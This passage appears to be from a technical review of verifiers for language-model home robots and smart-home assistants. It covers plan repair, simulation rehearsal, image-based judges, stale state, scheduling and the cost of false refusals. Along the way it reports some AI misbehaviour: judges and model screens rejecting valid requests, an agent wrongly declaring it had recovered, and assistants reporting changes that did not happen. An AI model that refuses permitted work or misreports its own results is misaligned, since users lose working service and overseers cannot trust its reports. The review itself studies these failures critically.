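For the milk plan, GAVEL could add the opening and closing steps without calling the model again.

Wang and colleagues tested GAVEL on 100 household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K that needed an average of 12 actions each. They also tested repair and error messages separately, using their own version of SayPlan's feedback loop:

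| Method | Qwen3-4B: success | Model calls | Time | Qwen3-8B: success | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.8% | 1.0 | 9.2 s | 41.2% | 1.0 | 13.3 s |
| Errors returned to the model | 55.4% | 3.4 | 27.6 s | 76.4% | 2.7 | 24.6 s |
| Repair by code only | 67.7% | 1.0 | 9.2 s | 76.2% | 1.0 | 13.5 s |
| Repair, then errors returned | 88.8% | 1.7 | 15.0 s | 91.8% | 1.5 | 15.5 s |

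Repairing plans with code added almost no time. It worked as well as sending error messages to the larger model, and better than sending them to the smaller one, which often couldn't correct a mistake even after receiving an error message. Combining the two methods worked best, because code can insert a missing step but can't infer that washing a plate means running the dishwasher.

In a harder test, 500 instructions each contained two to five tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 19.9% of them alone, 75.6% with error messages and 92.6% with GAVEL. On 100 of these instructions, the success rates of two larger models also rose, from 24.6% to 99.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 38.6% to 99.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

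GAVEL added no more than 0.2 seconds to the larger models' average planning time, so those models must rarely have needed a second attempt. Code must have fixed almost all of their faulty plans, which suggests that most of the faults were omissions, such as not going to an object before grasping it or leaving a door open. The 24.6% is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-5.6 Sol understands household tasks. A model can handle the difficult part of planning and still need a check for simple omissions.

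These results probably overstate what GAVEL would achieve in a real kitchen. The checker has rules for the same nine actions that the test simulates, so it can predict their effects almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues also ran the 100 single tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K's full simulator, and every outcome matched that of their faster version, but they didn't test whether an arm could reach the objects or avoid collisions.

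In the 500-instruction test, 38 failures remained with Qwen3-8B. Of these, 21 came from identifying the wrong objects in the request, nine from unmet goals and only five from plans that couldn't run. The check compares the plan with the goal extracted from the request, so it can't catch a mistake in that goal. If the model that reads the request extracts "juice" instead of "milk", the code will confirm that the plan correctly delivers juice.

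Automatic repair also adds actions that nobody asked for. Opening a fridge is usually harmless, but the same method might open a medicine cabinet or unlock a door to reach an object. Permission checks should therefore run on the repaired plan as well as the original.

### Rehearsing the plan in a copy of the room

Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, build a simulation of the robot's actual surroundings and try the plan there first. The robot scans the room and makes a map of its objects. Software then finds or generates a three-dimensional model of each object and places it in AI2Thor. A language model decides which actions each object supports, such as opening or slicing. When a planner writes a plan, PerceptTwin checks it in two ways:

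1. The simulator runs the plan and returns an error if an action's preconditions aren't met.
2. A second language model, the judge, compares the states before and after the plan with the person's request. It answers "correct", "incorrect" or "unsafe" and gives a reason.

The planner can revise its plan after each of up to five rounds of feedback.

The judge is useful for requests that are hard to turn into formal goals. When a person says "prep the veggies", it can infer that the robot should slice both the onion and the pepper. It can also detect dangers that the preconditions don't cover. In one case, it flagged that the robot had used a knife about 0.75 metres from a person.

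Gauthier and colleagues tested five simulated tasks, such as stacking coloured blocks in a given order, with five runs of each. Feedback raised the success rate from 24% to 88% for GPT-5, from 8% to 48% for GPT-5 mini, and from 0% to 12% for GPT-5 nano. The results don't separate the effect of the judge from that of the precondition errors. Gauthier and colleagues don't report the average number of model calls or the planning time.

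Building the copy took about five minutes for a scene with around 30 objects when the software chose models from a library, and about an hour when it generated them. The faster method is probably good enough for checking plans, because how the objects look matters little. But five minutes is too long to wait before every request, so the robot would have to reuse the copy and update it when something moved.

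The judge can also cause false refusals. It twice rejected a block tower because it required the tower to be inside a box, which nobody had asked for. Gauthier and colleagues checked the final verdicts by hand and found them accurate, except that the judge mixed up "unsafe" and "incorrect" in a bomb scenario.

Gauthier and colleagues also asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed. Watching the simulation improved their accuracy by up to 18% on plans that broke a precondition. One task was to put a mug in a fridge. A person can pick up the mug and then open the door with the other hand, but a one-armed robot must open the door first. The researchers suggest that language models may also overlook this because they learn from human text.

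#### When a robot learns to predict the outcome

A rehearsal can also use a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. In 42 real scenes, the world model in *Verify2Act* (2026) ranked a correct plan first 71% of the time, compared with 6% for random choice.

In the same study, approval by a weaker world model was no sign that a plan would work. The model failed to verify 38% of the plans before the system ran out of attempts, and the robot carried them out anyway. These unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the verified ones. Developers should make the same comparison for their own checks. They should also decide what the robot does when the system runs out of attempts. Near people, the safest choice is usually to stop and ask.

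### Judging a plan from a camera image

Another approach is to give a vision-language model an image of the scene, the request and the plan, and ask whether the plan is correct. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. They created faulty plans by changing an object, a target, or the order or number of steps in correct plans. They also trained the model to judge from images whether the robot had completed each action.

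Guardian correctly accepted 92% of valid plans and rejected 85% of faulty ones. Its success depended on the type of fault:

| Fault | Caught by Guardian | Would a rule-based verifier catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory steps | 100% | Yes, if they break a precondition or undo the goal |
| Wrong place or object state | 90% | Only if the result conflicts with a precondition or the goal |
| Steps in the wrong order | 88% | Yes, if the order breaks a precondition |
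| Missing step | 86% | Yes, if a later step or the goal depends on it |
| Wrong object | 63% | Only if the goal names the right object |

A rule-based verifier with complete rules and an accurate state would catch the missing fridge step every time. An image-based judge will sometimes miss it, but it doesn't need a formal list of preconditions. It can also detect things the recorded state lacks, such as a puddle on the floor or a drawer that someone has just opened. But it can't detect milk behind a closed fridge door, whereas a scene graph can store where the robot last saw it.

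The judge can also hallucinate. Pacaud and colleagues had a person review 300 of Guardian's decisions about plans and completed actions. Across three test sets, 68% to 93% of the errors began with an incorrect description of the image. If the judge describes a closed fridge as open, sound reasoning from that description will lead it to approve the faulty milk plan. Guardian's answers always agreed with its written reasoning, so comparing the two wouldn't have exposed these errors.

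A rule-based verifier also fails if its record wrongly lists the fridge as open. But a developer can find that entry, correct it and rerun the check with a predictable result. An error in a vision-language model's reading of an image is harder to trace and fix.

Guardian took 4.3 seconds per check on a powerful NVIDIA H100 graphics processor when it wrote out its reasoning. A version trained on the same reasoning but answering without writing it out took 0.68 seconds, and its accuracy on plans was 83%, compared with 84% for the slower version. The faster version is probably the better choice for a robot that checks every plan.

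A poor judge can reduce the number of tasks a robot completes. On a real robot arm under normal conditions, the planner completed 34 of 60 tasks without a judge, 28 with an untrained model as judge and 44 with Guardian. The untrained model often couldn't tell success from failure, so it probably made the robot redo steps that had worked. In these runs the judge also checked each action after the robot performed it, so the results don't isolate the effect of the plan check.

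Other systems combine image-based judges with further checks. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, check each plan against the initial scene before another model turns it into robot code. They list as limitations that their system needs more computing power and relies heavily on vision-language models. They don't test the plan check separately.

In *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a vision-language model reads the scene and, with each action, must list the preconditions it assumes and the changes it predicts. Before the robot acts, code compares this list with a stored record of the scene. If the model lists the fridge as open and the record lists it as closed, either could be wrong, so the robot has a good reason to look again.

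### Who writes the preconditions

In SCLPlan, a human expert writes the rules in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. Byrd and colleagues also labelled by hand which types of object the robot could pick up and which could hold other things. The work is limited because the rules describe the robot's actions, not every object in every home. GAVEL has nine actions and PerceptTwin has ten.

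PerceptTwin's preconditions are fixed, but a language model determines which actions apply to each object. This lets it handle unfamiliar objects, but the checker can contain hallucinations. If the model wrongly labels a cooler as impossible to open, the simulator will reject a workable plan that involves opening it. Byrd and colleagues mention research in which language models write the preconditions too, which carries the same risk.

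If the rules omit a precondition, the checker approves plans that will fail. In the milk example, GAVEL's rules reject the faulty plan because they require any container around the object to be open. PerceptTwin's published rule for picking something up requires only that the robot is nearby and has a free hand, so that rule alone would let the plan through, although the simulator might still block it. Yang and colleagues' rules would also let it through.

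An unnecessary precondition causes false refusals or wasted actions. The rules in the milk example require an empty hand to close the fridge, so the robot has to make a second trip. If it can push the door shut with its arm while holding the milk, that rule is too strict. Byrd and colleagues argue that adding their checks has no downside, since the language model still handles whatever the rules leave out. This is true when rules are missing, but a wrong rule can make the robot perform worse than it would without the checks.

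If the rules leave out an effect of an action, the checker can approve a step that won't work several steps later. For example, if opening the fridge door blocks a drawer beside it and the rules omit this, the checker will approve a later step that uses the drawer. Other requirements, such as whether the arm can reach an object without hitting something, depend on exact shapes and positions. GAVEL doesn't check these, and VLM-DEWM leaves them to the software that controls the robot's movements.

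Rana, Haviland and colleagues warn of a related problem in SayPlan, where writing a suitable error message for every possible failure may become impractical as the number of actions and object states grows. A checker that lists the missing facts, like the Python example above, avoids this because it generates its messages from the preconditions.

Developers can test the rules on plans that a robot has already carried out successfully. If the checker rejects one of these plans, either a rule or the recorded starting state is wrong. To find missing rules, developers can delete one step at a time from these plans, much as Pacaud and colleagues did to create faulty plans. For example, deleting `open(fridge)` should make the checker reject the milk plan. If it doesn't, the rule for taking things out of containers is incomplete.

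## When the environment changes after the check

A verifier checks a command against a snapshot of the environment, so its verdict holds only for the moment of the snapshot. In the example home, someone might say "make the balcony light half as bright", and ten seconds later another person might switch that light off by hand.

| Time | Event | Recorded state | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Software takes the snapshot and sends the request to the model | On, brightness 80 | On, brightness 80 |
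| 10 s | The other person switches the light off | On, brightness 80 | Off |
| 20 s | The model writes `balcony.light.set_brightness(40)` and the verifier accepts it | On, brightness 80 | Off |
| 21 s | The light receives the command | On, brightness 40 | Depends on the light |

Some lights ignore a brightness command while they are off, so the assistant reports a change that didn't happen. Others turn on in response, even though someone has just switched them off.

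A gap of 20 seconds is realistic. In SimuHome, Seo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 took an average of 23 seconds to handle an explicit command that could be carried out, and GPT-5.1 took an average of 79 seconds.

If the environment changes between the check and the action, the result can be what programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied ten open-source web-browsing agents on pages that changed while the agent was planning, and all ten made such errors. Agents that clicked at a position on the screen hit whatever had moved there. Agents that addressed a button by its identifier often avoided that mistake, but they still bought things after the price had changed. Home commands can fail in a similar way. Suppose a user asks to halve the brightness of a lamp that is at 80, and the model writes a command setting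 `balcony.light` to 40. If someone dims the lamp before the command runs, the name still refers to the right lamp, but 40 is no longer half its brightness.

### Reading the state again

The simplest remedy is to read the relevant values again just before sending the command. Jiang and colleagues rechecked web pages just before each click, which cut the gap between check and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. They couldn't eliminate the gap, so a page can still change between the last check and the click.

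How much this helps depends on how often the state changes. If people change a device at random, on average λ times per second, the chance of a change during a gap of t seconds is

1 − e^(−λt)

If someone adjusts a lamp every ten minutes on average during a busy evening, the chance that it changes between the check and the command is 3.3% for a gap of 20 seconds, 0.02% for a tenth of a second, and 95% for a command scheduled half an hour ahead. A second reading just before the command runs therefore nearly solves the problem for immediate commands, but a check made at scheduling time reveals little about the state in which the command will run.

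The browser safeguard stops the agent whenever it detects a change to the page. The same rule in a home would cause many false refusals, because temperature readings change all the time. The software should compare only the values the command depends on. Halving a lamp's brightness requires the lamp to be reachable, switched on and still at 80, but switching it off only requires it to be reachable.

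Ordinary code should do the second reading, because models are poor at judging when one is needed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models, shown conversations with timestamps, agreed with people on whether to look something up again or rely on the earlier answer. No model scored above 65%, and guessing would score 50%. A general reminder that time had passed hardly helped. Detailed rules with examples helped some advanced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, but few others.

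Combining the reading and the action in one tool also keeps the model from pausing between them. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) tested this with an agent that used office software, and the average gap between reading and action fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Rewording the requests to discourage risky plans helped much less, reducing the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66.

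A second reading can also show that a device has gone offline. The 2025 prototype in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents*, a study of building-energy assistants, checks a device's status before sending it a command. When a user asked it to set the kitchen kettle to 80 degrees, it found the kettle offline and suggested checking the network settings.

If the new reading differs from the old one, the program can sometimes recalculate. If the other person had dimmed the balcony light to 60, for example, a request to halve the brightness would now mean setting it to 30. If the light is off, the request no longer has a clear meaning, so the program should hold the command and tell the user.

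### Attaching a condition to the command

A command can carry the facts it relies on, so that the last piece of software before the device can test them:

```
{
  "command": "balcony.light.set_brightness(40)",
  "only_if": {"available": true, "state": "on", "brightness": 80},
  "expires": "21:14:33",
  "expect": {"state": "on", "brightness": 40}
}
```

The expiry time prevents a command from running if it has waited too long in a queue, for example while the home network was down. The last line states what the program should find after the command runs.

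In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a home system in which several language-model agents share a versioned record of the home. Each command that changes something must include the version of the record it was based on and a short-lived permit that specifies the device, the operation and the allowed range of values. The software in front of each device rejects a command if its permit has expired or its version is out of date.

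In live tests, the system rejected all five out-of-date commands and all five with expired or invalid permits, and no valid ones. The test home had only about ten devices. In a larger home, a single version number for the whole record could cause false refusals, because switching on a kitchen light would invalidate a pending command to the balcony. Keeping a separate version number for each device avoids this. The method also depends on devices reporting changes. If someone uses a wall switch and the lamp doesn't report it, the version number stays the same and the command goes through.

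### Making commands safe to repeat

Sometimes a device carries out a command but its reply gets lost, so the software sends the command again. This does no harm if the command names a final state. Switching a light off twice leaves it off, but toggling it twice switches it back on. Similarly, repeating a command to lower a thermostat by 2 degrees takes it from 21°C to 17°C instead of the intended 19°C. Matter, the device standard that SimuHome follows, has both "off" and "toggle" commands for lights.

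But a final value can also be out of date. If a user asks for "2 degrees cooler" when the thermostat is at 21°C, and someone turns it down to 18°C while the model is still processing the request, setting it to 19°C makes the room warmer. The program should therefore send the final value with the condition that the starting value has not changed.

After sending a command, the program should read the device's state again and compare it with the expected state. It has to wait long enough before checking, because a lamp may take a few seconds to fade. With heating, it can confirm the thermostat's setting at once, but the room may need an hour to reach that temperature.

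Repairing a failure is harder for a model than carrying out an ordinary request. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on 25 cases such as power cuts, offline services and automations that had stopped halfway. The best average F1 score was 49%, although some of the same models score close to 90% on HomeBench's mixed instructions. The test compares each answer with one expected solution, so it may mark down repairs that would have worked. Still, a developer should write fixed procedures for the common failures, such as retrying once and then telling the user.

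### Why scheduled commands fail more often

SimuHome returns an error when an immediate command breaks a device's rules, so the agent can fix the problem and try again. Seo and colleagues tested four models on explicit commands and found that in over 40% of the successful episodes, the model had recovered from an invalid call.

Scheduled commands give the agent no such help. The scheduling tool takes a start time and a list of commands, and returns only a confirmation that it has registered them. If a command fails when its time comes, the agent receives no error. Success rates, in percent, were as follows:

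| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a set time, such as "in ten minutes" | 50 | 60 | 12 | 100 |
| After an event, such as the dishwasher finishing | 46 | 72 | 34 | 92 |
| Coordinating two or more appliances | 34 | 56 | 32 | 44 |

On possible commands for immediate execution, the two models had scored 84% and 86%.

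The gap comes partly from missing feedback and partly from the time calculations that scheduling requires. But in the simplest type, only two of GPT-4.1's 25 failures on possible requests were time errors. Thirteen were errors in controlling the device, which include wrong commands and skipped steps such as switching it on first.

Seo and colleagues argue that software can't validate scheduled commands in advance, because the home may change before they run. This applies to the home's state, but the registry seldom changes, so a verifier can check the device, operation and parameters when a command is registered, then check the current state just before execution.

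SimuHome's scheduler accepts only clock times, so for "when the dishwasher finishes, turn off the kitchen lights", the agent has to predict when the dishwasher will finish. If someone pauses the dishwasher, the lights go off too early. A rule that waits for the event itself avoids both the prediction and the error. *SMH-Bench* includes such rules, for example one that turns off a foyer light after the kitchen has had no movement for fifteen minutes. A stored rule may wait for months, so the software should check it again whenever the registry changes.

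#### Requests with contradictory times

The impossible requests in the first two rows of the table contain a contradiction. For example, a person might ask for a light "in eight minutes from now, which will be 11:25 AM", when eight minutes from now is some other time. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to stop and explain such conflicts. GPT-4.1 did so in only 12% of cases, and in 40 of its 44 failures it didn't detect the contradiction, but it always detected when a command named an absent device.

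Models that reason at length did far better. GPT-5.1 handled all 50 of these requests correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 94%. Once ordinary code has extracted the two times, it could do the same by adding eight minutes to the clock time and comparing the result with 11:25.

Reasoning helped much less when several appliances had to meet a deadline. For example, a person may ask for the washer and dishwasher to finish by 5:30 when one can't finish until 6:00. GPT-5.1 handled 44% of the impossible requests of this type correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 50%. Code can again compare each appliance's remaining time with the deadline, but the model still has to identify the appliances and the deadline correctly.

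Newer models still have trouble with timing. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several on an adapted version of SimuHome that included 15 tasks with timing requirements. Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements on ten of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on eight, a difference too small to rank the models. All three averaged between 92% and 95% on the adapted test as a whole, so a high average can hide missed deadlines. The agents often submitted a schedule, but the device was not in the required state at the required time.

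#### Self-review and notice of failure

Seo and colleagues tested two ways for GPT-4.1 to recover from scheduling failures on requests that could be carried out. In self-review, the simulator prompted the agent every five minutes until the command was due, and the agent could inspect the home, cancel the schedule and write a new one. After the command had run, the simulator prompted the agent to check the home again without indicating whether anything had gone wrong. In the second method, the simulator compared the device's state with the correct result at the scheduled time and notified the agent of any mismatch.

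| Request | Initial failures | Recovered by self-review | Recovered after notice of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a set time | 25 | 2 (8.0%) | 15 (60.0%) |
| After an event | 27 | 5 (18.5%) | 15 (55.6%) |
| Coordinating appliances | 33 | 0 (0.0%) | 22 (66.7%) |

Counting recoveries after a failure notice as successes raises the success rates to between 76% and 80%, close to GPT-4.1's 84% on immediate commands. Some of those recoveries would have come late, because the agent learned of the failure only when the command was due.

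Self-review probably did so badly because the agent judged the result by its own reading of the request. If it had misread the request when it wrote the schedule, it would accept a wrong outcome as correct.

The notice is an idealised condition, because the simulator has a record of what the user wanted and a real home does not. A developer can still reproduce part of it by having the program store the expected state with each scheduled command, read the device afterwards and report any mismatch to the agent. This catches commands that the device ignored or rejected, but not commands that ran correctly at the wrong time or on the wrong device.

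### Rehearsing a schedule in a fast simulator

SimuHome can run faster than real time, so Seo and colleagues propose that agents use it to try out a schedule before committing to it. The agent would copy the current state of the home into the simulator, run the schedule and check the result. If a fan setting had no effect because the air conditioner was off, the agent could add a step to turn it on first. They suggest repeating the simulation as the scheduled time approaches, but they haven't tested the idea.

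A rehearsal should work well for rules that don't change, such as the order of commands. Predictions about the room are less reliable. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the simulator adds up the effects of the devices and then moves the temperature, humidity and dust level slightly towards the room's normal values:

new value = x + α × 0.1 × (b − x)

where x is the value after the devices have had their effect, b is the normal value, and α sets the speed of the return. For temperature, α is 0.0002, so an unheated room loses half its extra warmth in about 58 minutes. For humidity it is 0.01, which halves the excess in 69 seconds. Few bathrooms dry that fast after a shower. Seo and colleagues describe the equations as simplified and the constants as adjustable, so a developer could fit them to records from the actual home before relying on them for deadlines.

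No simulator can predict that someone will open a window, pause the dishwasher or unplug the lamp. After a schedule passes in simulation, the system therefore still needs to check the current state just before running it, and again afterwards.

### Checking before and after each robot action

A robot's surroundings change for the same reasons, and also because its own actions fail. A cup may slip from the gripper, or half a lemon may roll off the plate. Checking the whole plan before the robot starts can't detect any of these changes.

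VAP-TAMP, the system that Oloo and colleagues published in April 2026, checks each action twice. To pick up a cup from a table, for example, it works as follows:

1. The robot goes to the table and takes an image.
2. A vision-language model answers questions about each precondition, such as whether the cup is on the table and whether the gripper is empty.
3. If a precondition is false, the software corrects the scene graph and a planner writes a new plan from there.
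4. Otherwise the robot picks up the cup, and the software records the expected effect, "robot holding cup".
5. The robot takes another image and the model checks that effect. If the grasp failed, the software corrects the graph and plans again.

If an image doesn't settle a question, the robot moves its camera and looks again.

Oloo and colleagues ran 100 trials on a real wheeled robot with one arm, using four tasks: moving a cup to another room, cutting a lemon, storing firewood and taking a plate from a cluttered table. Something unexpected happened in 72 trials. VAP-TAMP completed 88% of the trials, compared with 76% for OK-Robot and 69% for COWP, two earlier systems that also respond to unexpected situations. Since VAP-TAMP failed only 12 trials in total, it recovered in at least 60 of the 72 disturbed ones. Most of its failures were physical, such as bad grasps.

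Oloo and colleagues attribute much of VAP-TAMP's lead over OK-Robot to its moving camera. But the two systems differ in other ways, and they did not test VAP-TAMP with the camera movement switched off, so the movement's contribution is uncertain.

A simulation with a fixed viewpoint tested checks of an action's preconditions and effects separately and together. The simulator made actions fail at set rates, which were 50% for grasps and cuts. Average success over five household tasks was 66.5% with both checks, 53.0% with only the effects check and 41.5% with only the preconditions check.

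Checking effects probably mattered more than checking preconditions because the simulated failures happened during the robot's own actions. If the last action in a plan fails, there is no later precondition check to catch the mistake. Checking preconditions might matter more in a home where people often move things between actions. Oloo and colleagues also found that asking about visible facts, such as "Is the robot holding the cup?", worked better than asking whether an action had succeeded.

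A robot can notice a change and still fail if it keeps using old measurements. Dai and colleagues had models assemble Lego structures with simulated robot arms. In one case, a two-brick structure had drifted by about 21 millimetres, but GPT-6 Astra treated this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. In another, the supporting bricks had moved by about 7 centimetres. Claude Opus 5 declared that it had recovered, then planned to place the next brick where the supports used to be. To prevent this, code can store each object's position and the time it was measured, and block any placement on an object that has moved since then.

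## What checking costs and when it pays

Each check described so far can block a good command, and those that call a language model also take time and tokens. Whether a check is worth adding depends on how often people ask for impossible things and how much harm a wrong action would do.

### The break-even point

On HomeBench's single-device requests, DS-IA raised exact match from 14.07% to 87.04% on invalid requests, a gain of 72.97 points, but lowered it from 66.96% to 50.40% on valid ones, a loss of 16.56. If a share q of all requests is invalid, DS-IA raises overall success when

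q × 72.97 > (1 − q) × 16.56

which means that q must be above about 18.5%. In HomeBench, 52% of single-device requests are invalid, so DS-IA comes out well ahead. If only 5% were invalid, overall success would fall from about 64% to 52%.

This calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure on an invalid request is w times as bad as one on a valid request, the left side is multiplied by w, and the break-even point falls:

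| w | DS-IA pays if more than this share of requests is invalid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

A weight of ten may suit a command that heats the wrong room, but it is too high for most of the failures in this test. When the plain model fails on an invalid HomeBench request, it has probably named a device that doesn't exist, so nothing in the home responds. A clear refusal is more useful than no response, but the improvement is hardly worth ten successful commands. Developers should reserve the weight of ten for failures that would change a device's state.

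The calculation also treats DS-IA as a single package. In the ablation by Jin and colleagues, the language-model screening in Stage 1 added only 5.4 percentage points to the rejection rate for invalid single requests. If 5% of requests are invalid, Stage 1 cancels out that benefit when it spoils about one in 350 valid requests. Jin and colleagues don't report how many it spoiled.

A rule-based verifier breaks even at a much lower rate of invalid requests. If the registry is complete and includes the names people use, the verifier rejects only commands that could not have run anyway, so it is worth using even when invalid requests are very rare.

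### How often people ask for the impossible

There seems to be no published count of how often people ask for devices their home lacks, but two studies of real use offer rough substitutes.

In *Reject or Not?*, Men, Hu and colleagues (2025) labelled 11,913 utterances from the logs of Midea, a Chinese appliance maker. Of the 10,130 that were device commands, 232 were obviously unreasonable, such as setting an air conditioner to 40°C, and 26 asked for something that Midea's products don't support. Together these were 2.5% of the commands. The true share of invalid commands is probably higher, because the labels don't record whether the household owned the device.

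*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) covers 15 Alexa speakers that older adults used at home for four weeks. Alexa could not fulfil 130 of the 2,552 requests (5.1%) even though it heard them correctly. Those 130 include questions and requests for music as well as device commands. Alexa misunderstood the intent of another 204 requests, so misunderstandings were more common than requests beyond its abilities.

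Both figures are far below 18.5%. Suppose a household gives ten device commands a day. Mozilla found that Google Home users gave a median of ten commands of all kinds on days when they used the assistant. If 2.5% of the household's commands were impossible, DS-IA would correctly handle one more impossible command every five or six days but fail on one or two more possible commands every day. For the gains to offset the losses, correctly handling an impossible command would have to be worth about nine times as much as carrying out a possible one.

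Men and colleagues' results show the same problem with other models. They gave the models written rules but no list of the home's devices, and asked them to accept or reject each utterance. GPT-5-Chat rejected 37% of the unreasonable commands and 5.6% of the supported ones. At the frequencies in the log, those rates would produce about 85 correct refusals and 551 false ones.

Their own system, a trained 3-billion-parameter model that also receives the household's history and its past mistakes, rejected 42% of the unreasonable commands and 0.8% of the supported ones. Even the 0.8% rate would produce 78 false refusals for every 97 correct ones, because supported commands are much more common.

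If the registry gave the air conditioner's limits, a range check would reject 40°C every time. A lookup is also better suited than a model to catching requests for devices that don't exist. In *MIST* (2026), a test of spoken smart-home conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 10.6% of the cases where it should have asked a question. But all the Gemini 2.5 models tested failed in more than 70% of the cases where they should have told the user that a device didn't exist.

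### What a false refusal costs

A false refusal can do more than waste the few seconds it takes to repeat the request. In the study of older adults, participants resolved only about a quarter of errors on their next attempt. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) found that when an assistant fails at a task, people often stop using it for that task for a while (*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*).

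Some false refusals come from applying the capability test too literally. *MiCU* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Xiaomi's home assistant, describes a user who asks to set a desk lamp to "Bright mode". The lamp has no such mode, so a verifier would reject a command to select it. But the user wants more light, which the lamp can provide. A good response is to raise the brightness and tell the user what changed.

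Rejecting a command can also be dangerous. Two of the Qwen2.5 models in the example home wrote the front-door lock command in the wrong format, and Masood and colleagues point out that such failures could leave the door unlocked. If a verifier rejects the command after the resident has gone to bed, nobody may notice. Locking therefore needs a parser that tolerates formatting errors and an alert if the door is still unlocked afterwards.

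### Did DS-IA save expensive tokens?

Jin and colleagues also counted the tokens that DS-IA used on 1,000 HomeBench tasks, with and without Stage 1:

| | Without Stage 1 | With Stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 calls | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stage 1 tokens | 0 | 3,262,848 |
| Stage 2 calls | 1,000 | 819 |
| Stage 2 tokens | 2,982,070 | 2,554,231 |
| All tokens | 2,982,070 | 5,817,079 |

Stage 1 of DS-IA nearly doubled the total number of tokens. Jin and colleagues argue that DS-IA is still efficient because the tokens added in Stage 1 are mostly prompt text, which a model reads quickly and in parallel, while the tokens avoided in Stage 2 are mostly code, which a model writes slowly, one token at a time.

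The token counts don't support that argument. Without Stage 1, each Stage 2 call used about 2,980 tokens. HomeBench's description of a home takes about that many, and a command such as `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` takes perhaps a dozen. So nearly all of the 428,000 tokens saved in Stage 2 must have been prompt tokens too.

Stage 1 may have increased the number of tokens the model wrote. Its prompt should be shorter than the Stage 2 prompt, which also lists the functions, but each Stage 1 call used about 3,260 tokens, most likely because the reply was longer. If that reply averaged 100 tokens and a Stage 2 answer averaged 30, Stage 1 would have added 100,000 written tokens and saved about 5,400. These averages are guesses because Jin and colleagues don't separate the tokens read from those written. They also don't report how long either version took.

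A Stage 1 call uses more tokens than the Stage 2 call it might prevent, so Stage 1 would have increased total token use even if every request had been impossible. The reason to use Stage 1 therefore has to be that it prevents forced grounding.

### How long people have to wait

Seo and colleagues timed whole episodes in SimuHome, including all of the agent's lookups and commands. The table shows the average time and the success rate for two models:

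| Request | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command, possible | 22.9 s, 84% | 78.6 s, 86% |
| Explicit command, impossible | 9.4 s, 88% | 54.3 s, 92% |
| Indirect request, possible | 23.6 s, 44% | 109.4 s, 80% |
| Set time, with a contradiction | 12.3 s, 12% | 13.5 s, 100% |

For explicit commands that the home could carry out, GPT-5.1's extra reasoning added almost a minute and produced one more success in 50 episodes. Seo and colleagues note that people expect a nearly instant response, so even GPT-4.1 is slow for a light switch.

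In the last row, by contrast, GPT-5.1 caught every contradiction and took only about a second longer than GPT-4.1, probably because it could stop as soon as it detected that the times didn't match. A developer could therefore send requests that mention a time to a reasoning model and use a faster model for requests like "turn off the light".

A rule-based verifier avoids this choice. Looking up a room, a device, an operation and a range in a table held in memory takes far less than a thousandth of a second and uses no tokens. Rereading a device's current state takes longer, because the request must cross the home network, but still only a small part of 22.9 seconds. Code should therefore do every check it can, and the model should handle only the questions that depend on what the person meant.

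### Which calls a local model can handle

Running a smaller model at home avoids the charge for each call. In their October 2026 study, Kasnesis and colleagues tested this separately for the five kinds of model call in Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system. These are accuracy scores in percent, with each call's share of what the hosted model, Claude Sonnet 5, cost to run:

| Call | Qwen3.5 4B | Gemma4 12B | Gemma4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of Sonnet 5's cost |
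|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request by type | 91.7 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 94.4 | 0.5% |
| Choose the kind of Home Assistant task | 92.9 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 92.9 | 0.5% |
| Write device commands | 50.9 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 | 81.3% |
| Plan an automation | 52.0 | 76.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 14.3% |
| Write code for it | 38.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 3.5% |

The model call that writes device commands is the one that needs grounding, and it accounts for most of the cost because its prompt contains the whole registry, an average of 28,122 tokens for Sonnet 5. The 116 test requests cost $9.86, or about 8.5 cents each. At ten commands a day, that is roughly $26 a month, and a model-based screen that read the same registry would nearly double it.

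The two larger Gemma models did this job almost as well as Sonnet 5. Gemma4 26B refused all 32 requests in the groups that named a device the building lacked or gave a plausible name for an absent one, and Gemma4 12B refused 31. Sonnet 5 got five requests right that Gemma4 26B got wrong, and Gemma4 26B got none right that Sonnet 5 got wrong. The difference is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.062), but it may well be real.

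Local models were slower at this call, though. Gemma4 12B averaged 14.0 seconds and Gemma4 26B averaged 10.1 on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. Sonnet 5 took 3.2 seconds, including network time. The 26B model is faster than the 12B one because it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token.

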